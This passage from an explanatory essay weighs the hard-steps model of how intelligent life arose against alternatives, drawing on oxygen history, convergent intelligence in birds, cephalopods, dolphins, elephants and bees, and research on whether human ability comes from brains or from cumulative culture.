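The figure for animals is much less certain. In one experiment, clusters of yeast cells grew much larger both without oxygen and at 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27 per cent. Moderate oxygen may therefore have held back the evolution of large bodies. But the ancestors of animals could probably draw water past their cells with whip-like flagella, which yeast lack, so moderate oxygen may have limited them less.

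Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the two earliest candidates, the origin of life and photosynthesis, because the air contained almost none until photosynthesis produced it. Mills and colleagues instead point to the formation of oceans and the end of heavy meteorite bombardment for the origin of life, and suggest cooler seas, more land or more fresh water for photosynthesis.

These windows explain only part of the delay. The oldest fossils of complex cells are at least 500 million years younger than the first lasting rise in oxygen, although the cells may be older than their fossils. Humans appeared about 400 million years after there was enough oxygen for them.

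That last wait is consistent with intelligence being either easy or hard to evolve. Suppose that the human window opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years. If intelligence typically takes 400 million years to evolve once there is enough oxygen, about 98 per cent of planets at that stage will produce it in time. If it requires a single extremely unlikely event, almost none will, but about 27 per cent of those that do will produce it as early as we did. Among planets that succeed, our date is only about 1.4 times as likely if intelligence is easy to evolve as it is if one hard step is needed. The date is stronger evidence against several hard steps since oxygen reached modern levels. If there were three, only about 2 per cent of successful planets would finish this early.

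The model is also incomplete without an explanation of why oxygen rose when it did. Otherwise the coincidence that puzzled Carter remains, with a slow geological process in place of a slow biological one. Mills and colleagues think the rise may have been only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved. Estimates of how long the first lasting rise took range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. On other planets, the same process might be faster or slower, or never happen. If it was unlikely to finish in time on Earth, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological. Intelligent life could then be rare even if intelligence evolves easily wherever there is enough oxygen.

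Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. They claim to have a justifiable alternative that scientists can test.

### Catastrophes and dead ends

Another possible reason for our late arrival is that disasters kept setting life back. In one version, gamma-ray bursts from exploding or colliding stars repeatedly damaged life across the galaxy, and intelligence could evolve only when the bursts became less frequent. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) tests this idea with a model of five fairly easy steps, each with an expected wait of a tenth of the habitable window. Without catastrophes, about 97 per cent of planets would complete all five in time. Catastrophes that undo the last three steps can delay intelligence, but the first two should still happen early.

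The history of the Earth doesn't fit this pattern. Complex cells took well over a billion years to appear, and complex animals took about another billion, although both evolved in the sea, where gamma-ray bursts should do less harm. Fossils also don't show disasters repeatedly wiping out animals whose brains had grown larger. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall conclude that any alternative to Carter's argument must explain why several earlier transitions were slow, as well as why humans came late.

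Separate environmental windows meet this demand better than catastrophes do, because they can delay each step for a different reason. But the explanation is incomplete, because nobody knows what delayed complex cells after oxygen rose, or whether low oxygen really delayed animals.

Catastrophes could also make hard steps look easy. Suppose that a step leaves life fragile until the next step makes it safe, and that a catastrophe destroys fragile life every 55 million years on average, or 1 per cent of a 5.5-billion-year window. If the next step has an expected wait of a thousand windows, it will happen before the next catastrophe only about once in 100,000 attempts. But in the histories where it does, the average gap between the two steps is only about 55 million years, and the gap would be almost the same for an even harder step. A rapid series of steps may therefore have been extremely improbable.

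If complex life is more fragile than simple life, the hard steps should also come closer together towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that earlier studies may therefore have missed some hard steps, including recent ones. This weakens Hanson's inference that our ancestors passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years.

Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect. If a lineage that can't lead to intelligence is likely to fill a niche first, one that can has to evolve unusually quickly to get there before it. So exclusion can help the case for easy intelligence by making an easy innovation look unique, but it can also stop a planet from ever producing intelligent life.

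### Evidence from other planets

Astronomers may eventually distinguish between these possibilities by using telescopes to study the air of Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, few of these planets should show signs of life. If life starts easily but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard, many should have life but very few should have oxygen-rich air. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on older planets, and signs of technology should be common on planets that are old enough. On Earth, researchers could test the model by measuring more precisely what conditions each group of organisms needs and comparing these with the geological record.

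Finding oxygen on many planets would count against most of the proposed early hard steps, but intelligence could still be rare. The main evidence on that so far is that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that if there were no hard steps in our past, the Great Filter must lie ahead of us. Mills and colleagues point out that most scientists who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little. Limited searching is a good explanation for the lack of signals, but a weaker one for why nobody has settled the Earth. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers their alternative to hard steps but still looks for bottlenecks in the genetic code and symbolic language.

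## Did intelligence evolve more than once?

Large brains, flexible learning and tool use evolved several times in separate lineages, but only one lineage has built a technological civilisation. This repetition is strong evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to animals as clever as crows without extraordinary luck, but much weaker evidence that it can get from crow-level to human-level intelligence without such luck.

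Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, but not necessarily more than once. Humans could still exist and ask the question if crows, octopuses and dolphins were all as simple as jellyfish. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait.

### The likelihood of a second instance

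Suppose that our ancestors took some step, such as evolving a complex brain from a simple nervous system. Let β be the expected wait before another lineage takes it too, and let τ be the time that other lineages have had. If the chance per year is constant, the step has a chance of Δt/β of happening in any short period Δt. To find the chance that it never happens during τ, we multiply together the chances of its not happening in each short period, which gives e^(−τ/β). The rest of the probability is on at least one more instance:

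chance of a second instance within τ = 1 − e^(−τ/β)

When β is much longer than τ, this is approximately τ/β, so a step that is ten times slower is ten times less likely to happen again. The dates of our own ancestors' steps don't provide such a test, because the likelihood of those dates levels off for very slow steps.

The table takes τ as 500 million years, which is a little less than the time since our ancestors split from those of octopuses.

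| Expected wait for another instance | Chance of one within 500 million years |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | 99% |
| 500 million years | 63% |
| 5 billion years | 10% |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10^19 years | 1 in 20 billion |

A single repeat makes extremely slow steps very improbable. Suppose someone starts with a log-uniform prior over a step's expected wait, from a million years to 10^19 years. She gives a 69 per cent probability to an expected wait of more than 10 billion years. After learning of a second instance within 500 million years, she should lower this to about 0.7 per cent. Her probability of an expected wait longer than a trillion years should fall from 54 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent.

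This calculation relies on the assumptions that the chance per year is constant, that the lineages are independent, and that the other animals took the same step as our ancestors.

### Birds

Birds and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, estimates that this animal had an encephalisation quotient (EQ) below 0.1. EQ compares an animal's brain size with what is normal for its body size, and the average living mammal has an EQ of 1.

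For much of the twentieth century, anatomists thought birds acted mostly on reflex, because bird brains lack the neatly layered cortex that seemed necessary for advanced thought in mammals. The neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno describes the equivalent parts of a bird's brain as "unspecified balls of neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

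Bird brains are also small, but they contain far more neurons than their size suggests. For *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) broke brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples. Parrots and songbirds, which include crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives the counts for the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, which birds use for complex learning. Across the study's 28 species, parrots had between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons there, and songbirds had between 136 million and 2.17 billion. The number appears to matter for behaviour, since *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size* (Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues, 2022) connected it with how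 often birds invent new ways of feeding.

In a well-known experiment on bird intelligence, researchers put a small bucket of food in a vertical tube and left a straight piece of wire nearby. A New Caledonian crow named Betty bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket out, although nobody had trained her to. Biologists later found that wild New Caledonian crows bend plant stems when they make tools, so she may have relied partly on an inherited habit.

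A broader comparison is more convincing than an example of one intelligent crow. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that young ravens performed about as well as adult great apes on a set of tests designed for primates. The tests covered physical skills, such as judging quantities, and social skills, such as communication. Goffin's cockatoos, a species of parrot, make different wooden tools for wedging, piercing and scooping, and use them in sequence to open a single fruit.

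Two papers in *Science* in February 2025 tested whether birds and mammals had inherited the brain circuits behind such abilities or evolved them separately. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, García-Moreno and colleagues compared how the circuits develop in embryos. According to *Rethinking brain evolution*, the neurons that do similar work in adult birds and mammals form in different places and at different times. These differences are hard to explain if both groups inherited the finished circuit.

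*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared the genes that individual neurons use in birds, mammals and reptiles. Birds and other vertebrates have mostly the same types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other cells. But most of birds' excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, differ from those of mammals. The main exceptions are in a few regions such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

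So birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately, but partly from the same components. Quanta Magazine called the two studies the clearest evidence yet that complex cognition has separate origins in the two groups. It also noted that a third study pointed to some inheritance from their common ancestor.

Intelligence may even have evolved more than once among birds. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots, unlike other birds, have a greatly enlarged relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Parrots have about 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with about 1 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

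### Octopuses and their relatives

Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid are a better test than birds of whether intelligence evolved independently. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and may not have had a brain at all, whereas the ancestor we share with birds already had a forebrain. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Its central brain surrounds its gullet and has dozens of specialised lobes. The nautilus, a distant relative that kept its shell, has a much simpler ring of nervous tissue in the same position.

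In one experiment, seven octopuses first learned to open an L-shaped box containing food. The researchers then put the box behind a transparent wall with a hole that the box fit through only at the right angle. The octopuses had to combine pulling with pushing or letting go. In later versions, the researchers changed the starting angle or made the wall opaque. The octopuses slowed down at each change, but all seven learned every version.

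Researchers have also tested whether cuttlefish can wait for a better reward. Each cuttlefish saw two kinds of prey in separate chambers and could eat the less attractive one immediately or leave it alone until the other chamber opened. The animals waited between 50 and 130 seconds, which is comparable to some large-brained vertebrates, and those that waited longest also learned a separate task faster. In the wild, one species of octopus carries coconut shells across the seabed and later assembles them into a shelter.

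These abilities show that evolution can produce complex learning without a vertebrate brain. But octopuses may not have taken the same step as our ancestors. Much of an octopus's nervous system controls its eight boneless arms, and most octopuses live only a year or two, so they have little time to use what they learn.

### Dolphins and elephants

Whales and dolphins are more closely related to us than birds are. Lineweaver dates the last common ancestor of dolphins and humans to about 85 million years ago and gives it an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 0.2. Dolphins now score between 4 and 5, more than any primate except humans.

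By one count, a pilot whale's cortex has about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number, although other methods suggest far fewer. A dolphin's cortex is thinner than ours and lacks a distinct version of the layer that receives most incoming signals in primates.

In the 1980s, researchers taught a dolphin named Akeakamai a language of gestures in which order changed the meaning. One order meant "take the hoop to the pipe," and another meant "take the pipe to the hoop." She obeyed many sentences she had never seen before. In a later experiment, researchers marked two dolphins with ink where the dolphins could see it only in a mirror. Both swam to the mirror and turned to look at the marks.

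Elephants split from our lineage about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks them with the non-human great apes for their tool use, sense of number, empathy and response to mirrors. In one experiment, a young elephant named Kandula rolled a large cube under some food hanging out of reach, then stood on the cube. An elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as ours, but about 98 per cent are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. The neuron count is therefore a poor guide to intelligence unless we know where the neurons are.

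### Bees

Bumblebees, which have fewer than a million neurons, can do something similar to what Kandula did. SciTechDaily's *Bumblebees May Hold the Secret to How Intelligence Evolved* (2026) describes a review in *Science* by Lars Chittka and Stanley Heinze. In one experiment covered by the review, bees learned to move a ball and climb onto it to reach nectar. They could steer the ball towards a target even when the target was out of sight. In another experiment, bees learned to open a two-step puzzle box by watching trained nestmates, although no bee worked out the solution alone.

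Chittka and Heinze think bees could have acquired these abilities by modifying old circuits, without entirely new neural algorithms. Bumblebees have about 50 times as many Kenyon cells, neurons used in memory, as fruit flies. If adding more cells of an existing type is enough to produce these abilities, at least part of the path to intelligence may be as smooth as Non-hard Intelligence requires.

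But bees also make the other experiments harder to interpret. If an animal with a million neurons can use a ball as a step, then using objects like this may not need anything close to human intelligence. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, adds that success at one task does not reliably predict success at others. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own even when the difference is extremely subtle, yet they feed the cuckoo chick, which looks nothing like theirs.

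### What the lineages inherited

Convergent evolution is evidence only about the difficulty of steps that happened after the lineages split. Humans, octopuses and bees all inherited nerve cells from their common ancestor. If nerve cells were extraordinarily hard to evolve, every animal with a nervous system would have benefited from the same piece of luck, so counting intelligent species would not show how hard that step was.

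Less obvious inherited traits could matter too. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which have very different structures in humans, octopuses and flies. All these eyes detect light with proteins called opsins, and some of the same genes, including PAX6, control their development. The common ancestor of these animals already had both the opsins and the genes. Some obscure genetic mechanism of the same age could likewise have made complex brains possible in several lineages, and that mechanism might have been very unlikely to evolve.

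Octopuses therefore provide evidence about more of the evolution of intelligence than dolphins do. Their abilities are evidence that no step between the earliest nervous systems and a complex brain required great luck, while dolphins' abilities are evidence of this only for steps after the first placental mammals. But dolphins' brains are much more like ours, so we can be more confident that they evolved through the same steps. The more independently a lineage evolved, the harder it is to know whether its intelligence is the relevant kind.

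### Is human-like intelligence convergent?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks that evolution was bound to produce something like us. In his book *Life's Solution* (2003), he collects hundreds of cases of convergence. For example, both marsupials and placental mammals produced sabre-toothed hunters, and flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He infers that the problems of living have few good solutions and that evolution repeatedly produces them, and he counts intelligence among them. He also suspects that life very rarely begins, which explains the book's subtitle, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. If he is right on both points, civilisations are rare but premise 2 of the evolutionary argument is still true.

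Lineweaver calls the belief that other species would evolve human-like intelligence the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the film in which apes take over from humans. He is replying to Conway Morris, Carl Sagan and the radio astronomer Frank Drake. Drake had argued, mainly from skull measurements by the palaeontologist Harry Jerison, that fossils show a steady increase in brain size in all kinds of animals.

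Lineweaver objects that Jerison's graph shows a trend because humans chose to plot the trait in which they are most extreme. A graph of nose length relative to body length would show an impressive rise from the elephant's ancestors to the modern trunk, but this would not mean that evolution favours long noses. When Lineweaver removes the lineages of birds, dolphins, and hoofed and carnivorous mammals from Jerison's graph, all the remaining increase is on the line leading to humans. Most other groups stayed about the same after they split from the human line.

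This is a good reply to Drake, but the evolutionary argument does not need a general trend. For premise 2, it is enough that *some* lineage succeeds on most planets with life. Mayr objected that intelligence had evolved in only one of more than 28 major groups of animals, or two if octopuses count. But a trait that appears in one lineage out of a million could still be almost certain to evolve somewhere on a planet with many millions of species.

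Lineweaver argues that the birds and dolphins that converged with humans were never truly independent of them. He estimates that lineages that evolved eyes separately had been apart for only about 12 per cent of the history of life. For the rest, they had the same ancestors, which accumulated genetic "toggle switches" that later evolution could adjust in only a limited number of ways. He thinks dolphins and humans both got larger brains because they had the same switches, which beings on another planet would not have.

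The percentage exaggerates the problem. For most of those billions of years our ancestors were single cells, and a long shared history without brains does not explain why brains later became complex. We need to know which inherited traits made complex brains possible and how likely those traits were to evolve. The 2025 studies of birds and mammals answer part of this question. They support Lineweaver on the inhibitory neurons, which the two groups inherited, and Conway Morris on most of the excitatory neurons and on how the circuits form.

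Lineweaver also argues that a niche for intelligence would not have stayed empty for billions of years. He points out that Sagan defined the "functional equivalent" of humans as anything that can build a radio telescope, and then expected some aliens to qualify. Humans are the only known species that does. If our closest relatives on Earth have not evolved this ability, Lineweaver sees no reason to expect it of creatures that share no ancestors with us. But our relatives may not have had time to evolve it, and the first species to build a radio telescope will necessarily be the only one on its planet that has done so.

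### Why are large brains so recent?

Complex brains are much younger than the lineages that have them. Lineweaver remarks that octopuses have evolved separately from us for about 600 million years without coming close to building a radio telescope, but the most elaborate octopus brains probably evolved within the last 150 million years or so. Early relatives of octopuses had shells and probably had simple brains like the nautilus's. Fossil skulls give better dates for vertebrate brains.

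| Group | Brain size early in its history | Later brain size | When most of the increase happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales and dolphins | EQ about 0.5 | EQ 4–5 in dolphins | In bursts about 35 million and 15–20 million years ago |
| Elephants | EQ about 0.2 | About ten times higher | In the last 30 million years |
| Monkeys and apes | EQ about 1 | EQ 3–4 in most apes | Mostly in the last 27 million years |
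| Parrots | Similar to other birds | Similar to apes for their body size | Probably by 30–40 million years ago |
| Crows | Similar to other songbirds | Similar to apes for their body size | Probably in the last 15 million years |

Animals have been common for about 540 million years. If whales, elephants, parrots and crows had each been equally likely to evolve large brains at any time in that period, the chance of all four doing so in the last 66 million years would be about 1 in 4,500. Something must have made large brains more likely to evolve later in that period.

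The evolution of intelligence may have depended on the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, in the end-Cretaceous extinction. Perhaps dinosaurs had kept other animals small and simple. Even the brainiest dinosaurs outside the bird lineage, the troodontids, had brains only about as large for their bodies as those of chickens and ostriches. If intelligence needed this kind of disaster, then crows and elephants benefited from the same luck as humans, so they are poor evidence that intelligence can evolve without it.

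The delay makes this explanation less convincing. Mammals quickly grew larger after the extinction, but their brains did not begin to catch up for about another ten million years. The increases in the table came later still and at different times. The extinction may have been necessary for these increases, but it was clearly not enough to cause them.

Other proposed triggers have similar problems. Cooler weather might have helped warm-blooded animals keep large brains from overheating, but parrots evolved theirs in the tropics, and monkeys and elephants in warm regions. *The Role of Carbon Dioxide in the Evolution of Intelligence* (Bardi, 2025) suggests instead that low carbon dioxide levels over the last 50 million years made it easier for animals to clear the gas from brains that use a lot of energy. That explanation would apply to many groups at once, but it is still only a hypothesis.

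Large brains may also have needed only time to evolve. Suppose that relative brain size in each lineage is as likely to rise as to fall. It can't fall below zero but has no obvious upper limit, so the largest relative brain size will tend to increase as lineages diverge. The number of species has also grown greatly, giving large brains more chances to evolve. In 1983 the palaeontologist Dale Russell fitted a curve to the highest known EQ at each date, and on his curve it doubles about every 50 million years. A random walk alone would produce slower growth, but the increasing number of species could account for the difference.

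These explanations imply different things about how easily intelligence evolves. If brains grew because species multiplied and useful traits accumulated, other planets with animals should eventually get similar results. If there was a trigger, τ in the formula is only the time since the trigger. Several lineages then evolved large brains within 66 million years, so the step must be easy once conditions are right, but those conditions may be rare. Shulman and Bostrom think this kind of luck matters less for AI, since engineers are unlikely to face a problem that corresponds to geology or asteroids.

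### From clever animals to technology

We cannot apply the likelihood calculation to the final step to human intelligence, because we know of only one instance of it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the minds of octopuses and crows may work in ways that evolution could not easily have extended to the human level. They compare such minds to chess programs, which beat humans at chess but use methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks.

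*Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack the pyramidal neurons that form long-distance connections in a mammal's cortex, and so need more neurons to do the same computations. If so, the design of a bird's brain might become inefficient at a much larger size. Nobody has observed this, because a flying bird can't carry a much larger brain.

Lineweaver points to dolphins, whose group has had large brains for about 20 million years without developing technology. This is weak evidence, even ignoring the difficulty of making fire or tools underwater without hands. If dolphins took 100 million years on average to develop technology, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that they had none after 20 million.

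A planet can also have more than one lineage that might develop technology. On Earth, at least eight have evolved fairly advanced intelligence: octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales, apes and two groups of monkeys. If each would take a billion years on average to develop technology, at least one would almost certainly do so in the 1.1 billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. But if each would take 10 trillion years, the chance would be less than 0.1 per cent, and we can't tell from the animals themselves which figure is closer.

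The speed of human evolution suggests that the final step from ape-like to human intelligence was easy. Suppose that animals about as intelligent as apes first appeared 40 million years ago, and that the window for completing this step stays open for another 1.1 billion years. If it was a single hard step, only about 3.5 per cent of the planets that complete it within the window would do so in the first 40 million years. If the step typically takes 40 million years, about 63 per cent would. Our early arrival is therefore about 18 times as likely if the step was easy as if it was hard.

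That ratio would be much smaller if large animals were likely to die out long before the Earth became uninhabitable, since a shorter window makes early success less surprising. The ratio also does not rule out the kind of fluke Dornhaus suggests. She doubts that ordinary selection for survival explains the human brain, and thinks our ancestors may have preferred intelligent mates, much as peahens prefer peacocks with elaborate tails. Exaggerated intelligence might then be as rare as a peacock's tail. But sexual selection has exaggerated many traits in many animals, so on a planet with several large-brained lineages, it might well have eventually exaggerated intelligence in another one.

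It is also unclear what the final step was. Mills and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly found supposedly unique human abilities, including tool use, in other species, though usually to a lesser degree. They conclude that the basis for calling human intelligence a hard step is uncertain.

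## Are humans capable because of their brains or their culture?

Human abilities probably come from both brains and culture, but most of what separates a modern engineer from an ape is knowledge that other people worked out first. It is less clear how much our ancestors' brains had to change before that knowledge could start to build up. If the change was small, AI developers who can match an ape's brain may not need much more progress to build AGI.

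Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. According to one account, the general intelligence hypothesis, the extra tissue improves every kind of thinking, so people remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. On this view, culture is mainly a product of clever individuals.

The rival account credits cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Its best-known defenders are the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, the ecologist Peter Richerson and the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet. People copy a technique accurately enough to keep it, someone improves it, and others copy the improved version.

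Henrich often cites European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Inuit, but nobody had taught them to hunt seals through the ice. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution*, one reader objects that explorers did not need to copy Inuit methods exactly, since they could make weapons from the wood and metal of their ships. Another reader, John Schilling, argues that passing on inventions is worthless if nobody can invent anything.

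The dates give the cultural account stronger support. The earliest known *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 years ago, had brains about as large as ours, but farming, writing and engines appeared within roughly the last 12,000 years. Some archaeologists suggest that a later improvement in the brain made culture change faster. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that an improvement about 100,000 years ago could explain the signs of modern behaviour at African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but not why those signs disappeared and came back later.

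### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call et al., 2007) tested the two accounts by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. They should have outperformed the apes on every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans are specialised for learning from each other.

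| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% correct | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

At that age a child's brain is more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, yet the children were no better overall at dealing with objects. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no sign of a single general ability behind all the tasks. They conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not just a matter of "more cerebral horsepower".

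However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them, so a general advantage could appear later in childhood. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

The tests may also miss real differences in intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely similar to the apes' scores. If the tests cannot distinguish a monkey from an ape with a much larger brain, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that they are equally intelligent.

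### Solving problems together and alone

Cumulative culture requires people to build on earlier solutions as well as copy them. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested this by giving animals and children a three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

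After 30 hours with the puzzle box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and four others had reached the second. No capuchin monkey reached the last stage in 53 hours. But 15 of 35 children aged three and four reached it within two and a half hours. The children instructed each other 23 times and gave away 215 stickers, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 successful children had either received this kind of help or mostly copied others. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity.

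The original experimenters had not tested whether children could solve the puzzle box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time for up to 20 minutes each, and nine reached the last stage. Nineteen never completed the first stage, compared with eight in the original groups, so being in a group may have mainly helped children get started.

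This result gives some support to the general intelligence hypothesis, because nine children each did alone in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees managed in 30 hours. But the comparison isn't entirely fair. An adult told the children what was in the box and encouraged them, and they had probably used buttons and dials before, so even the children who worked alone had some help from culture.

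### Learning what nobody invented

Two studies published in March 2024 challenged the view that only humans can copy behaviour they could not have invented. One was the bumblebee experiment mentioned earlier, in which bees had to push a blue tab aside before they could push a red one to reach sugar. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) left closed boxes with three colonies for 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained demonstrators, and five of the untrained bees learned the whole sequence.

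In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 other chimpanzees learned from watching.

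Humans probably don't owe their success only to an ability that bumblebees share. But in both experiments, people had invented the technique and trained the demonstrators. Bridges and colleagues had to add a temporary reward under the blue tab because the bees would not push it otherwise. The studies show that animals can learn a skill they could not invent themselves, but not that they can produce such skills without human help.

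The biologist Christophe Boesch has argued that some wild chimpanzees have a modest cumulative culture, citing local techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that nobody watched these techniques build up. We can only infer their history from differences between groups.

Accurate copying is also not enough, because culture improves only if learners tend to keep the better versions. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports that most chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way to open a box kept using it after seeing a more efficient one, until the researchers made the old method much less efficient. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that animal cultures can accumulate improvements but soon level off. They think human culture is special because it can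 keep developing in new directions.

### Tasmania and Oceania

If humans are capable mostly because of their culture, we might expect larger societies to have better technology, since their members have more people to learn from. Henrich (2004) made this idea precise to explain why Tasmanians had apparently lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago.

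In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky learner may do better than the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners:

average change in the best skill per generation ≈ β(ln N + 0.58) − α

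Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N. A skill improves if the formula's value is positive and decays if it is negative. A population needs about 620 learners to keep the skill if α is seven times β, and about 4,600 if α is nine times β. The population of a small island could therefore lose its hardest skills without anyone becoming less intelligent.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute both the model and the history in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. People in many small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best expert, and population size has no effect in the model if everyone learns only from a parent. Bone points, which were easy to produce, are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. They kept making seaworthy bark canoes and woven baskets, which were harder to produce.

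Michelle Kline and Boyd (2010) tested the idea on ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of fishing tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. The match was not perfect, since the Trobriand Islands had five times as many people as Tikopia but fewer kinds of tool. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations, across 40 farming and herding groups.

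Vaesen and colleagues counted eight similar studies that considered at least one other explanation as well as population size, and only two supported an effect of population. Neither of those two allowed for specialisation. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths, who get more practice, so it may have better tools for a reason unrelated to Henrich's model. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does.

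Experiments have also given the theory little support. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, successive groups of participants made paper planes after seeing planes made by earlier participants. Later planes flew further than earlier ones when each person saw the work of one earlier participant, but not when they saw the work of two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember.

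These results count against population size as the main influence on technology, but they do little to weaken the cultural account, because even the smallest of these societies depended on techniques that no single member could have invented from scratch.

### An ordinary primate brain, but a very large one

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. In 2009, she and her colleagues reported that the brains of four men had an average of about 86 billion neurons. They used the cell-counting method that Olkowicz's team later applied to birds.

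Neurons are less densely packed in larger rodent brains, so a rodent brain as heavy as ours would have only about 12 billion. In primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to the brain's mass, so a primate brain of our size should have about 93 billion, which is close to the human count. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

If she is right, our ancestors may have needed more of the same tissue rather than a new kind of brain. That would be encouraging for AI, because engineers can usually add hardware more easily than they can find a new design. But her finding doesn't explain why only our lineage grew such a large brain, and it leaves open whether other changes mattered too. Two brains with the same number of neurons can have different connections, and several genes found only in humans and their extinct relatives affect how the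 cortex grows.

The numbers are also less certain than they look. Her team worked out the primate trend from small species. The largest was a macaque, whose brain is less than a tenth the size of ours. In 2025 the mathematician Alain Goriely argued that nobody has counted the neurons in enough human brains to justify a figure as exact as 86 billion.

### How brains and culture could drive each other

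The two accounts are compatible if bigger brains and richer culture each made the other more useful. The hominin brain more than tripled in size over the last few million years. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) explains this growth with a model in which brains evolve to store and manage information that animals discover themselves or learn from others. A larger brain uses more energy, but the benefit outweighs this if there is enough useful knowledge to store in it. Animals with larger brains can then add to that knowledge, which makes an even larger brain worth having.

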